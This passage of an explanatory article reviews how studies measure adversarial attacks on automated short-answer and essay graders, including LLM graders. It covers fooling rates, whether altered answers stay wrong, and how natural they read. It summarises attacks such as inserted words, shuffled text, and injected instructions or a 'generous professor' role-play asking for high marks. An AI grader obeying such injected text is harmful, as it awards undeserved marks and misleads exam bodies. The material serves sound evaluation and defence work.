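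In *Investigating Universal Adversarial Attacks Against Transformers-Based Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, Silveira, Barbosa and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks by students without technical skills and also found differences between graders. Simple attacks deceived a grader based on BERT, but one based on Phi-3, a small language model, was less susceptible. Gemini agreed well with human graders on normal essays but sometimes gave very short texts higher grades than they deserved.

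The size of a gain also depends on how harshly the grader marked the honest answers. Llama's average gain of 83% on earth science is possible only if those answers originally received at most 17% of the available marks. A more generous grader would have left less room for improvement, so the same attack would have looked weaker.

Developers have released newer models since these tests, but no one seems to have published a repeat of the study on them, so an exam body using one would need to run its own test.

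### Would the score have risen anyway?

A language model may give the same answer different scores on different occasions, so if any rise in score counts as a success, some successes will be due to chance. The straightforward check is to grade the unaltered answers a second time and count how many scores rise. The June 2026 study averages five gradings of each answer to reduce random variation, but it doesn't seem to include this check.

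Averaging makes the scores steadier, but it can make the "any rise" rule easier to satisfy by chance. Suppose a borderline answer gets 1 point in 80% of gradings and 2 points in the other 20%. If the researchers grade it twice without changing it, the second score is higher 16% of the time. If they instead compare the average of five gradings with the average of another five, the second average is higher 34% of the time, because a single extra 2 is enough to raise it. Most answers are probably less borderline than this, so the rate of chance rises for a whole exam would be lower.

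The results for Claude suggest that chance doesn't explain the headline figure. If random variation alone produced success rates of around 50%, the instructions that Claude resisted should have had similar rates, but theirs were below 10%. This comparison is imperfect because the instructions may have made Claude stricter and other models may be less consistent. The average gains are less likely to be due to chance, because upward and downward variation tends to cancel out in an average and the researchers tested whether each gain differed from zero.

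Requiring a minimum rise in the mark also excludes small fluctuations. *How to Trick Your AI TA* (Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 attack techniques on six models that graded programming assignments out of 100. It counted an attack as successful only if the mark was more than 15% above the correct one, but doesn't make clear whether this means 15 marks or 15% of the correct mark. The most effective technique, which asks the grader to play a generous professor, succeeded 88% of the time and raised marks to an average of 51 points above the correct ones, an effect large enough to show up under any sensible rule.

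The results for weaker techniques are harder to interpret because the threshold applies to the difference from the correct mark, not from the mark that the same model gave the honest submission. Attacks using emoji counted as successful in 22% of cases, yet the average mark was 6 points too low. Several other techniques had success rates between 20% and 30% and an average difference close to zero or negative. A grader that makes large errors in both directions would produce this pattern without any attack. Almost all published rates are whole multiples of 1/122, so each is probably based on 122 submissions, although the full dataset has about 25,000. With 122 submissions, a rate of 22% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

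Automated graders can be too generous with honest work. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, GPT-4.1 scored Estonian 12th-grade essays an average of 4.68 points higher than human graders did, on a 27-point scale. An attack that had no effect would therefore appear to gain 4.68 points if it were measured against the human marks. The wording of the grading prompt can also change the marks that honest answers receive. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) reports that a short instruction to be strict made ten models less accurate on a machine learning exam but improved seven that had been marking too generously. Researchers should therefore use the same prompt for honest and altered answers.

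The "any rise" rule has the opposite weakness. The June 2026 study attacked all 100 answers to each question, including good ones, and counted a rise even where the grader had originally marked the answer too low. The attack may then only have raised the mark to what the answer deserved. The invented marks in the table below, out of 100, show how the two rules can disagree about an answer that deserves 40, taking the threshold to mean 15 marks.

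| Mark for the honest answer | Mark for the altered answer | Any rise? | More than 15 above the correct mark? | Undeserved marks from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | No | Yes | 0 |
| 25 | 40 | Yes | No | 0 |
| 40 | 48 | Yes | No | 8 |
| 45 | 70 | Yes | Yes | 25 |

The last column gives the mark for the altered answer minus the correct mark or the mark for the honest answer, whichever is higher. Calculating it requires human marks and the same software's mark for the honest answer. Both studies had the human marks, so they could have reported this figure.

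Even a careful comparison can leave doubt when effects are small. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested their company's scoring system, which uses GPT-5 models, on 545 answers about handling difficult situations at work or college. Adding one stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised the mean score from 3.11 to 3.28 on a scale of 1 to 5. Adding sentences that only named the skill under test or retold the scenario left the mean almost unchanged. Such controls help separate the effect of a particular sentence from the effect of adding any text.

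Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of the remaining noise. The mean rose to 3.21 when they introduced random errors into 10% of the characters, but it was between 3.06 and 3.14 at error rates of 5%, 15% and 20%. Typing errors are unlikely to improve an answer, so the rise at 10% is probably noise. If noise can shift the mean by up to 0.1, the stock sentence's gain of 0.17 is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

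## Whether the altered answer is still wrong

An altered answer counts as a successful attack only if it is still wrong. If the pupil in the germination example had replaced "help the plant stand up" with "take up water for the plant", any teacher would have accepted the new version too. A study that counts corrections like this as successful attacks overstates the threat. A program that tries hundreds of versions of each answer has many chances to correct the answer by accident.

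The adjustment is simple once someone has checked the altered answers:

valid fooling rate = fooling rate × share of successful altered answers that are still wrong

If an attack gets the grader to accept 20% of wrong answers, but the alterations have made a quarter of those answers right, the valid rate is 0.20 × 0.75 = 15%. The quarter is harder to measure than the 20%, because someone has to regrade the altered answers by a method more reliable than the grader under attack.

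### Keeping the meaning or keeping the grade

Many attacks on language software, such as TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, require the altered text to mean the same as the original. This rule doesn't suit exams well. Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Don’t take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer* that a correct answer rewritten with its meaning intact is still correct, so it can't show whether a grader rejects wrong answers. Starting from a wrong answer avoids that problem, but the rule then forbids many changes that don't affect the grade the answer deserves.

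Filighera and colleagues use a looser rule, which they call class equivalency. It requires only sample validity, so an answer's meaning may change as long as the label it deserves stays the same. In the table below, the change in the second row comes from their study, and the others are illustrations.

| Change to the germination answer | Same meaning? | Same deserved grade? |
|---|---|---|
| "stand up" becomes "stay upright" | Yes | Yes |
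| "immediately" added before "needs" | Not quite | Yes |
| "stand up" becomes "reach the light" | No | Yes |
| "help the plant stand up" becomes "take up water for the plant" | No | No |

The looser rule fits the exam better, since an examinee has no reason to preserve the meaning of a wrong answer. It also allows inserted words. A strict same-meaning rule would exclude most added adverbs because they nearly always change the meaning a little, but a single adverb seldom supplies a missing fact.

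"Not" is the obvious exception, since adding it to the invented false answer "Sand particles are smaller than flour particles" makes the answer true. Willms and Padó, in *A Transformer for SAG*, expect that adding or removing a negation will usually change the correct grade immediately. Filighera and colleagues therefore used a standard list to remove "not" and other very common words from their candidates.

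A list like this reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Words such as "never" and "hardly" can also reverse a statement, so anyone repeating the search should check that the list includes them. Adjectives can be a problem too. The one that fooled the BERT grader most often on the unseen answers was "higher", which appears 75 times in correct training answers and 14 times in incorrect ones. One likely reason is that "higher" is sometimes the right answer. If a question asks what happens when someone tightens a string, "it makes a pitch" is incomplete and "it makes a higher pitch" is correct. The researchers couldn't rule out such cases through the design of the attack, so they asked people to grade the altered answers.

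### The 2022 rating study

Filighera and colleagues recruited seven experienced graders for an online survey. All had university degrees and regularly graded short answers for university courses, mostly in computer science. They came from India, Iran, Syria, Slovenia and Germany, and were fluent but non-native English speakers. The researchers thought this background was sufficient for grading primary and middle school science. They also gave the graders reference answers and let them ask questions about the material.

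The researchers randomly assigned the graders to two groups. Four rated 30 original answers, and the other three rated the same answers with an adjective or adverb inserted. Each person worked alone and rated every answer from 1 to 5 for naturalness, correctness and suspicion. Correctness meant how accurately and completely the answer dealt with the question. After a pilot, the researchers added an explanation and examples for each point on the scales. They told both groups that someone might have manipulated some of the answers to fool an automated grader, but not what the manipulation might look like. The survey had no time limit and took 53 minutes on average.

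For each question, the researchers picked one pupil's answer at random and one altered version of it that the T5 grader had accepted. They then took the shortest answers that didn't refer to a graph, table or other outside material. They wanted ten from each of the three SciEntsBank test sets, but the unseen-questions set yielded only eight, so they took two more from the unseen-answers set.

This selection kept the survey under an hour, but it limits how far the results apply to the attack as a whole. In a very short answer, one extra word is a larger part of the text and may be more likely to matter. Short answers also give a grader less evidence of what the pupil understood.

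### What the correctness ratings show

The original answers had a mean correctness rating of 3.01 and the altered ones 2.81.

| Correctness rating | Original answers (120 ratings) | Altered answers (90 ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 28 (23%) | 25 (28%) |
| 2 | 14 (12%) | 13 (14%) |
| 3 | 30 (25%) | 22 (24%) |
| 4 | 25 (21%) | 14 (16%) |
| 5 (highest) | 23 (19%) | 16 (18%) |
| Mean | 3.01 | 2.81 |
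| Agreement between graders | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The agreement figure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when graders agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Both groups fell below the common benchmark of 0.67, so graders in each often disagreed about how correct an answer was. Filighera and colleagues consider this normal for short answers, where human graders have long been known to differ.

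To test whether the inserted words had made the answers more correct, the researchers averaged each answer's ratings and set a margin of half a point. Their test assumes that the alteration raised the ratings by at least 0.5 and rejects that assumption only if the data fit it badly. Finding no difference with a conventional test would be weaker evidence, because a small study can easily miss a difference that exists. The researchers compared every original with every altered answer. The original scored higher in 597.5 of the 900 pairs (a tie counts as half), apparently after they had subtracted the margin from the altered answers' ratings. If the true rise were 0.5, a result this strong would occur about 1.5% of the time (p = 0.015).

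So the test is good evidence against a general rise of half a point or more, but it doesn't rule out a smaller rise or show that every answer stayed wrong. If the inserted word had turned three of the 30 answers from completely wrong (1) to completely right (5), the mean would have risen by only 0.4, which is within the margin. The researchers had the ratings to compare the two versions of each answer, which would help to find such cases.

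The comparison also depends on who was in which group. Only three people rated the altered answers, so if they were slightly stricter than the other graders, that could hide a real increase. The test doesn't allow for this because it treats the answers, not the graders, as the sample. A better design would give every grader half of the answers in the original version and half in the altered one, and never both versions of the same answer. Differences in strictness would then affect both versions equally.

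### Were the original answers wrong?

SciEntsBank labels all 30 original answers as wrong, and T5 had graded them the same way. Yet experienced graders who could see the reference answer gave the originals a 4 or 5, meaning mostly or completely right, in 48 of 120 ratings (40%). The altered versions received a 4 or 5 in 30 of 90 ratings (33%).

The labels explain part of this, because many answers labelled "incorrect" are partly right and a five-point scale lets a grader give them credit. One question in the survey asked why sand and flour separate in water, and one answer was "Because one is heavy and high one is not", with "high" inserted. According to the key, the larger sand particles settle first and the smaller flour particles settle more slowly. The pupil noticed a relevant difference but didn't say which material is heavier or mention size, so one teacher might give half a mark and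 another none, and the inserted word doesn't help in either case.

The way attacks succeed probably explains more. BERT gave most of the wrong answers it rejected a probability of at least 0.8 of being incorrect, but those it later accepted because of the added words had mostly started between 0.45 and 0.65. The researchers don't report these probabilities for T5, which supplied the survey answers, but if T5 behaves similarly, a sample of successful attacks will contain many borderline answers. Human graders are also most likely to disagree with the label on these answers.

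The study therefore supports the claim that the altered answers were no more correct than before. It gives much weaker support to the claim that they were clearly wrong, since only 38 of the 90 ratings of altered answers (42%) were 1 or 2. If the same percentage applied to the 41 unseen answers on which the attack fooled T5, the graders would consider only about 17 of them clearly wrong. This is a rough estimate from a small sample of short answers, but it suggests that some of the undeserved grades in the published figures are generous decisions about half-right answers. An exam body could get a firmer figure by having its human graders mark the original answers first and attacking only those they agree are wrong.

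### Answers that are wrong by construction

Another way to avoid doubtful originals is to generate answers that can't be right. Ding and colleagues generated 25,000 such answers to ten science and English questions, each worth 2 or 3 points. The crudest answers were strings of random letters. An answer counted as rejected only if the grader gave it zero. A conventional grader that looks for sequences of letters and words rejected about 77% of all the generated answers, and a neural network rejected 53%. Each system accepted more than 90% of the random-letter answers on its worst question. The conventional grader gave full marks to the string "nswvtnvakgxpm", apparently because it contains pairs of letters, such as "kg", that are common in good chemistry answers.

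It takes no subject expertise to see that "nswvtnvakgxpm" is wrong, but the more an artificial answer resembles a real one, the less certain it is that the answer is wrong. In early trials, Ding and colleagues trained a simple language model on pupils' answers, but dropped it because it often produced correct content. When they listed keywords at random, they used only nouns, because a mixture of nouns and verbs might have made sense by accident. They also used GPT-2, an early language model, without training it on the exam answers.

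Ding and colleagues' most successful method on the conventional grader was to shuffle the words of correct answers. They treat every shuffled answer as wrong, arguing that a grader should accept "Pandas like to eat bamboo" but not "bamboo Pandas eat like to". This is debatable, because graders of short answers normally overlook bad grammar if they can understand the content. Willms and Padó made similar changes to answers about electric circuits, turning "there is a damaged bulb" into "bulb there damaged is a" and "is damaged bulb". They think human graders might well accept some of these, but they didn't test this.

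Word order matters more for some questions than for others. Readers can usually still understand "the battery is connected to the bulb" after its words are shuffled, but when "the sand is heavier than the flour" is shuffled, they can't tell which is heavier. The share of shuffled answers that a grader accepts is therefore hard to interpret until people have graded a sample for each question.

Willms and Padó also tried two changes with a much clearer outcome. The first was to write the same answer twice, which adds no information and so can't make a wrong answer right. This lowered the accuracy of their grader, based on the language model RoBERTa, by 4 to 9 percentage points across the test sets. The second was to generate random strings of words. The grader had learned that correct answers tend to be longer, so it rejected 95% or more of the short strings but accepted 57% of the long ones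 on the circuit questions and 67% on SciEntsBank.

Injected instructions are usually easy to judge as well. If an examinee writes a wrong answer and adds a sentence asking for full marks, the answer is unchanged and the added sentence contains no science. An assessor can confirm this by deleting the added text and checking that the rest matches the original word for word. The added text needs a closer look if software wrote it or it contains made-up grading examples, because either could include facts that belong in the answer. Any penalty for trying to cheat depends on the exam's rules and doesn't affect whether the answer is right.

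### Essays and the direction of change

An essay is rarely just right or wrong, so an assessor has to check whether the score moves in the direction the change deserves. *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) describes how a grader can fail this check by being over-stable, barely changing its score when the essay changes a great deal, or over-sensitive, changing its score a great deal after a tiny edit.

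They found both faults in the same systems. Shuffling the sentences of an essay changed the scores of three neural graders by only 2% to 10%, and about half of those changes were increases. But adding the words "loyalty gratitude friendship" made one of the graders, SkipFlow, raise the score of every essay on one topic, by an average of half the scale.

Two experts with more than five years in language testing compared original and modified essays. The researchers asked them only whether the score should change and in which direction, because people answer these questions more consistently than they assign scores. The experts agreed completely that shuffled and similarly damaged essays should lose marks. They recommended a lower score for 78% of the essays in which some words had been replaced with similar ones. They thought the few added words should lower the score slightly, so SkipFlow's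 large increase was wrong.

In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) asked 200 people to score original and altered essays.

| Change to the essay | Lowered the score | Raised the score | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song lyrics added | 91.8% | 3.2% | 32.8% |
| Grammar damaged | 91.3% | 6.2% | 39.5% |
| True but irrelevant facts added | 88.6% | 8.6% | 29.2% |
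| False statements added | 79.9% | 10.6% | 23.9% |
| Sentences repeated | 71.6% | 13.6% | 15.6% |
| Sentences shuffled | 68.6% | 14.5% | 24.2% |

Most human graders lowered the score for every change, yet the paper also states that all of them always gave the altered essay a lower score. Irrelevant truths lowered scores more than falsehoods did, which few people would have predicted. The researchers had expected the opposite from software, so it is worth checking with human graders even when it seems obvious whether a change should lower the score or which change should lower it more.

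The automated graders often raised the score instead. EASE did so for 83% of the essays with damaged grammar, though usually only slightly. LSTM-MoT, a neural network, did much better and lowered the score of about nine in ten altered essays. As with short answers, nonsense is the clearest test. Kabra and colleagues generated meaningless essays full of rare words, and a BERT grader gave them an average of 53 out of 60 on one topic.

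Over-stability is a fault in the grader, but it doesn't always help a cheat. An examinee who adds song lyrics to a finished essay and gets the same score has gained nothing. The lyrics help when they replace work, for instance when someone who can write only half an essay fills the other half with them and gets the score of a complete one. The fair comparison is with the half essay, which the examinee would otherwise have submitted.

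### Can software check the altered answers?

Human grading is slow, so many studies use software to check that an alteration hasn't changed too much. The simplest check looks for exact matches with correct answers, like the three in the 2025 ACTA study, but it would miss a correct answer worded differently.

A more common check is embedding similarity, which compares the meanings of two texts in much the same way as ACTA does. A result near 1 means the texts are very similar. This check is weak for exams because a right and a wrong answer can be nearly identical. "The sand settles first" and "the flour settles first" have the same topic and differ by one word, but only one is correct.

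A high similarity score can be misleading, as a recent study of film reviews shows. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) replaced words with synonyms so that software would mistake positive reviews for negative ones or the reverse. Their altered short reviews had an average similarity of 0.87 to the originals. But when ten volunteers read 50 altered reviews, they gave the original label only 70.4% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. One rival method had a higher similarity score than two others, yet the volunteers recognised the original label less often with it.

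The attack succeeded on 93.6% of the short reviews. Multiplying by 0.704 gives a valid rate of about 66%, which is still high but much less impressive. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because people can also disagree about unaltered reviews, and the study didn't measure that disagreement. On long reviews, where a few synonyms matter less, the volunteers gave the original label 90.6% of the time.

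Language models make better judges because they can be asked for a label instead of a general impression of similarity. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o label reviews from a slightly weaker version of the attack. It gave the right label to 91.5% of the original short reviews but only 66.2% of the altered ones, a problem that had largely not shown up in the similarity scores.

Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) inadvertently show in *Turning Bias into Bugs* that the question put to the model matters. Their attack uses a language model to restyle chatbot answers so that other models score them higher. To check that the meaning survived, they had GPT-5 rate the similarity of the two versions from −1 to 1. Format changes scored 1.000 or close to it, a false claim that other evaluators had approved the answer scored 0.940, and an invented book citation scored 0.717. They involved no human subject experts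 and concluded that the attack preserves meaning.

None of these numbers measures whether the answer deserves the same grade. An invented source might lower the grade of a history essay but make no difference in a chemistry answer. A language model that rewrites an answer may also improve it by correcting a mistake, even if its instructions forbid this. In the same study, having a model rewrite answers for clarity raised the score by at least a point on 64% of factual questions from one benchmark. Some of that rise may reflect grader bias toward polished prose and some may be real improvement, and an average similarity of 0.9 doesn't distinguish between the two.

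An assessor should give a language model the question, the answer key, and the original and altered answers, and use it to judge whether the altered answer deserves more marks. The assessor should first remove any injected instruction, which may influence this model as well. The model's judgements are useful for picking out doubtful cases, but they need testing against human grades, especially if the grader under attack is a similar model and may make the same mistakes.

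### When to ask subject experts

The need for experts depends on whether an alteration could add or remove something that earns marks.

| Alteration | Could it change the deserved grade? | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters, or a wrong answer written twice | No | Read a few examples |
| A fixed phrase or injected instruction | Only if it contains subject matter | Read the added text |
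| Inserted adjectives and adverbs | Occasionally | Experts grade a sample |
| Shuffled or shortened correct answers | Yes, depending on the question | Experts grade a sample for each question |
| Rewriting by a language model | Yes | Experts grade a large sample, or all of them |
| Padded or damaged essays | Yes, usually downwards | Experts judge the direction and size of the change |

Replies that list several options are a special case, because the exam's own rules decide whether they are wrong.

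The experts need to know the subject and the marking scheme. University graders can probably grade answers to a question about roots, but a question about tingling fingers and weakening legs needs someone who knows which diagnoses are acceptable. The experts should use the exam's own scale, so that a half-right answer gets the half mark it would get in practice, and they shouldn't know which answers are altered.

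The number of altered answers that experts grade limits what they can conclude. If they grade 30 chosen at random and find that none has become right, the true share of altered answers that are now right could still be as high as 10% (at 95% confidence). With 100 answers, that upper limit falls to about 3%. Either sample is large enough to show that an attack with a 50% fooling rate is a real threat. But if an attack adds only two or three percentage points to the grader's ordinary error rate, a few answers that became right by accident could account for much of the effect, so experts should grade every altered answer that the grader accepted.

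## Whether the altered answer reads like an examinee's writing

An altered answer can be as wrong as the original but read oddly enough for a human grader to notice. Researchers can measure naturalness in several ways, because a text with grammatical errors may still be clear, and a grammatical text may still sound strange.

| Measure | What readers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | Rate how likely it is that a person wrote the text | Readers understand the scale differently |
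| Grammar | Say whether the text has errors, or more errors than the original | Honest answers have errors too |
| Clarity | Rate how clear the meaning is | A confused pupil also writes unclearly |
| Finding the changes | Mark the words that they think someone changed | Guessing finds some of them |

The measures can give conflicting results for the same answer. Adding "immediately" to the germination answer leaves it grammatical and clear, but few people would write "it immediately needs to help the plant". Injected instructions are an extreme case, because a polite request for full marks is fluent English and could score well on all the measures except the last, although no honest answer would contain it. Naturalness is therefore most useful for judging attacks that change the wording of the answer.

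### Comparing with honest scripts

Real examinees make mistakes, so altered answers need to be compared with unaltered answers from the same exam. *SentAttack* (2026), a study of attacks on search software, uses a language model to rate fluency from 1 to 5, mainly by how many grammatical errors a text contains and how much they hinder reading. On that scale, the child's genuine phrase "that it stay the scratch" would probably score lower than an altered answer with polished grammar.

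Examinees have little reason to correct their language if marks depend on content. Walsh and Ivan wanted students to be able to ignore spelling, and their system's scores fell meaningfully only when random errors affected at least 35% of the characters. Whether a sentence looks normal also depends on the writer. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out that a sentence may look unremarkable in a kindergartner's homework but suspicious in an academic paper.

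*Style as a Confound* (2026), a study of software for detecting machine-written text, compares documents by non-native writers before and after professional editing, so that the author and content stay the same and only the language changes. An attack study can likewise compare each altered answer with its original, leaving the pupil's spelling and grammar unchanged.

### The 2022 naturalness ratings

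Filighera and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their survey of seven graders.

| Naturalness rating | Original answers (120 ratings) | Altered answers (90 ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 7 (6%) | 9 (10%) |
| 2 | 16 (13%) | 23 (26%) |
| 3 | 24 (20%) | 23 (26%) |
| 4 | 35 (29%) | 21 (23%) |
| 5 (highest) | 38 (32%) | 14 (16%) |
| Mean | 3.68 | 3.09 |
| Agreement between graders | 0.29 | 0.29 |

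The inserted words lowered the mean by 0.59 points, a difference that chance alone is unlikely to explain (p = 0.004). The effect size was 0.34, medium by the usual convention. Across all possible pairs of an original and an altered answer, the original was more natural in about 70%, counting ties as half.

The honest answers averaged well below 5, so comparing the altered answers with perfect prose would give a gap of 1.91 points, more than three times the gap between the altered and honest answers.

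The ratings of altered and honest answers overlap too much to identify which individual answers were altered. If an exam body treated a rating of 1 or 2 as a sign of manipulation, it would catch 36% of the altered answers but also flag 19% of the honest ones.

Agreement was low, partly because of one grader in the group that saw the originals. That grader's ratings barely correlated with those of the other three, which correlated with each other at 0.57 on average. The researchers kept the ratings because this grader agreed more with the others on the remaining questions and may have understood naturalness differently.

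One of the seven graders found it difficult "to differentiate between bad English and unnatural responses". All seven were non-native speakers who graded university work, so they may have had little experience of how American schoolchildren write. Filighera and colleagues suggest that American school teachers might be better at telling a manipulated answer from a poorly written one, but they didn't test this.

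### A survey of 378 readers

In the largest study of how altered texts look to people, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran nine word-replacement attacks on reviews of films and businesses. Each attack aimed to make software classify a positive review as negative or the reverse. They drew about 3,200 altered texts of at most 50 words from the successful attacks and recruited 378 adults through their own networks and a crowdsourcing site.

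Each person first read five altered and five original reviews in random order. They labelled each review as positive or negative, judged its grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. If they chose "altered", they marked the words they suspected. They then tried to pick out the changed words in four more altered reviews, this time knowing how many words had been changed. Finally, they compared those four reviews with the originals.

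Readers gave the right label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the originals. They called 60.3% of the altered texts computer-altered, but also 21.4% of the originals. They found 45.3% of the changed words when they didn't know how many had been changed, and 52.4% when they did. Based on the published counts, the attacks seem to have changed nearly a quarter of the words on average, so readers did roughly twice as well as they would have by picking words at random.

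| Attack | Right label | Called computer-altered | Changed words found (number known) | Clarity (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 45.3% | 2.64 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 39.4% | 2.88 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 44.3% | 2.40 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 2.34 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 46.3% | 3.06 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 57.8% | 2.70 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 63.7% | 2.26 |
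| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 54.7% | 2.72 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 65.9% | 2.71 |
| Original texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | – | 3.44 |

The first three attacks use a language model to suggest words that fit the context. BAE and CLARE produced text that seemed relatively natural, but readers labelled it correctly barely more often than chance. A word can fit a sentence and still reverse its meaning, so reading naturally is no evidence that an altered text is valid. FGA did well on both naturalness and correct labelling, but its settings let it change at most 20% of the words, while other attacks could change up to 40%.

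The number of replacements had a separate effect. When an attack replaced more words, readers called the text altered more often and found it less clear, but they spotted about the same share of the changed words. Clarity was closely related to the verdict, with readers calling 87% of the least clear altered texts computer-altered, compared with 26% of the clearest.

The published result for grammar is probably reversed. The survey asked whether each text respected the rules of grammar. Readers called 44.6% of altered texts computer-altered when the answer was "yes" and 73.0% when it was "no", which suggests that bad grammar makes a text look altered. Dyrmishi and colleagues report the opposite, apparently because they took "yes" to mean that the text contained errors. The same mistake would explain why people seemed to report fewer errors as the number of changed words rose, while a grammar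 checker found more.

Language proficiency had a smaller effect. Readers with professional proficiency called 64.6% of the altered texts computer-altered, compared with 57.0% for native speakers and 54.8% for people with limited proficiency. The paper describes the professional group as more accurate, but it gives these figures only for altered texts, and that group may also have called more of the originals altered.

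### From reviews to exam answers

The survey's percentages can't be applied directly to exams. Inserting one adverb into the 12-word germination answer makes one word in 13 new, or 8%, whereas the attacks on reviews changed nearly a quarter. Readers noticed heavier changes more often, so they would probably notice a single insertion less often than the survey's 60.3%. Dyrmishi and colleagues also warn that people may react differently to inserted words than to replaced ones.

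The readers were looking for alterations, and half of the texts in the first part contained some, whereas someone grading hundreds of scripts is mainly checking whether the science is right. But graders also read many answers to the same question and may notice an adverb that nobody else uses. Children's writing is rougher than most published reviews, so readers might call more than 21% of honest answers altered.

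Some of the patterns are more likely to hold in exams: fewer changes are harder to see, unclear text looks altered, and so do a fair number of unaltered texts. Examinees also have an advantage over these programs because they write the answer themselves and can put the memorised word where it sounds right.

### Four constraints and the cost of enforcing them

Morris and colleagues argue that an altered text should meet four constraints as well as fool the software. They illustrate the constraints with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

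| Constraint | Requirement | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The text still means the same | "summer's" becomes "winter's" |
| Grammar | The change adds no errors | "compare" becomes "compares" |
| Overlap | Most characters stay the same | Heavy misspelling throughout |
| Non-suspicion | The text doesn't look modified | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" |

Non-suspicion here means that a text doesn't seem modified, which is different from not suspecting an examinee of cheating. The researchers tested it by asking participants whether film reviews were real or computer-altered. Participants labelled 57% of the reviews altered by TextFooler and 19% of the originals as computer-altered, close to the figures in the later survey. Overall, 69.2% of their answers were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

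Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler. It rejected any change that added an error according to LanguageTool, a free grammar checker. It also required much closer similarity between each word and its replacement, and between the original and altered texts. They set the similarity limits at the point where people agreed on average that the meaning had survived. They enforced only meaning and grammar, and measured non-suspicion afterwards.

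| Texts | Success of the original attack | With all checks | Without the grammar check | Without the word-similarity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 15.0% | 87.1% |
| Business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 74.6% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 11.6% | 52.9% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | 9.0% | 69.8% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | 15.4% | 82.7% |

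Success fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, but the last two columns suggest that requiring attacks on exams to look natural would not make most of them fail. Removing the grammar check made almost no difference, so an attacker loses little by keeping the grammar correct. The requirement to preserve meaning caused most of the fall, and an examinee with a wrong answer can change the meaning as long as the answer stays wrong.

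The similarity limits make the altered text somewhat more natural, because they block replacements such as "gargantuan character interaction" for "great character interaction". People correctly identified 58.8% of the texts in a mix of originals and the stricter version's output, which is much closer to guessing. Enforcing naturalness would therefore have some downside in an exam, but nobody seems to have measured it on exam answers.

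The original attacks introduced some errors that were rare in the reviews. Across 3,115 altered texts, for example, mistakes like "can't compares" rose from 25 to 328. Learners of English make such mistakes, so these errors would probably stand out less in an exam script than in a film review.

### Changes made by people

An examinee might alter a text more naturally than a program does. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues tested this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), where 43 crowdworkers tried to fool a model that labelled film reviews. The crowdworkers could only replace single words and had to keep the meaning and grammar intact. After every change they saw the model's new prediction, and colours showed which words influenced it most. Other people then rated these altered reviews and the versions that four algorithms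 produced from the same 170 reviews.

| Who made the changes | Fooled the model | Successful texts that kept their label | Fall in naturalness (1 to 5 scale) | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 0.50 | 11 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.67 | 515 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.20 | 293 |
| FGA | 38.2% | 86% | −0.16 | 3,558 |
| PSO | 100% | 82% | 0.17 | 140,956 |

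The last two columns cover only altered reviews that fooled the model and kept their correct label. People's changes were no more natural than the algorithms', and chance could explain the differences. People's altered reviews also lost their correct label far more often than the algorithms' did. Multiplying the first two columns gives a valid success rate of about 28% for people and 92% for TextFooler.

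People were much more efficient, needing about 11 queries for a valid success. A student could more realistically make 11 queries than hundreds, though examinees would rarely get such detailed feedback. The strict rules also limited people's success. In practice rounds, they fooled the model 86% of the time when they could replace words without preserving meaning or grammar, and 80% of the time when they wrote a misleading review from scratch. Examinees can write anything, so the 48.8% may understate what people can do with the same feedback.

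### Perplexity and grammar checkers

Because human ratings take time, many studies use software scores instead. Guo and colleagues still measured fluency in 2026 with LanguageTool and perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is. A language model, often the old GPT-2, gives each word a probability based on the words before it:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per word)

A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely words. Attack studies usually treat a lower value as better.

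Lower perplexity does not necessarily make a text more like human writing. In *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), human text had a perplexity of 23.7, compared with 9.0 for output from the language model Mistral-7B. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports that the average perplexity of personal stories fell from 22.8 to 17.7 when GPT-5.4 rewrote them. But *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) found that non-native writers of English also tend to produce more predictable text, so it warns against treating low perplexity as a sign of machine writing.

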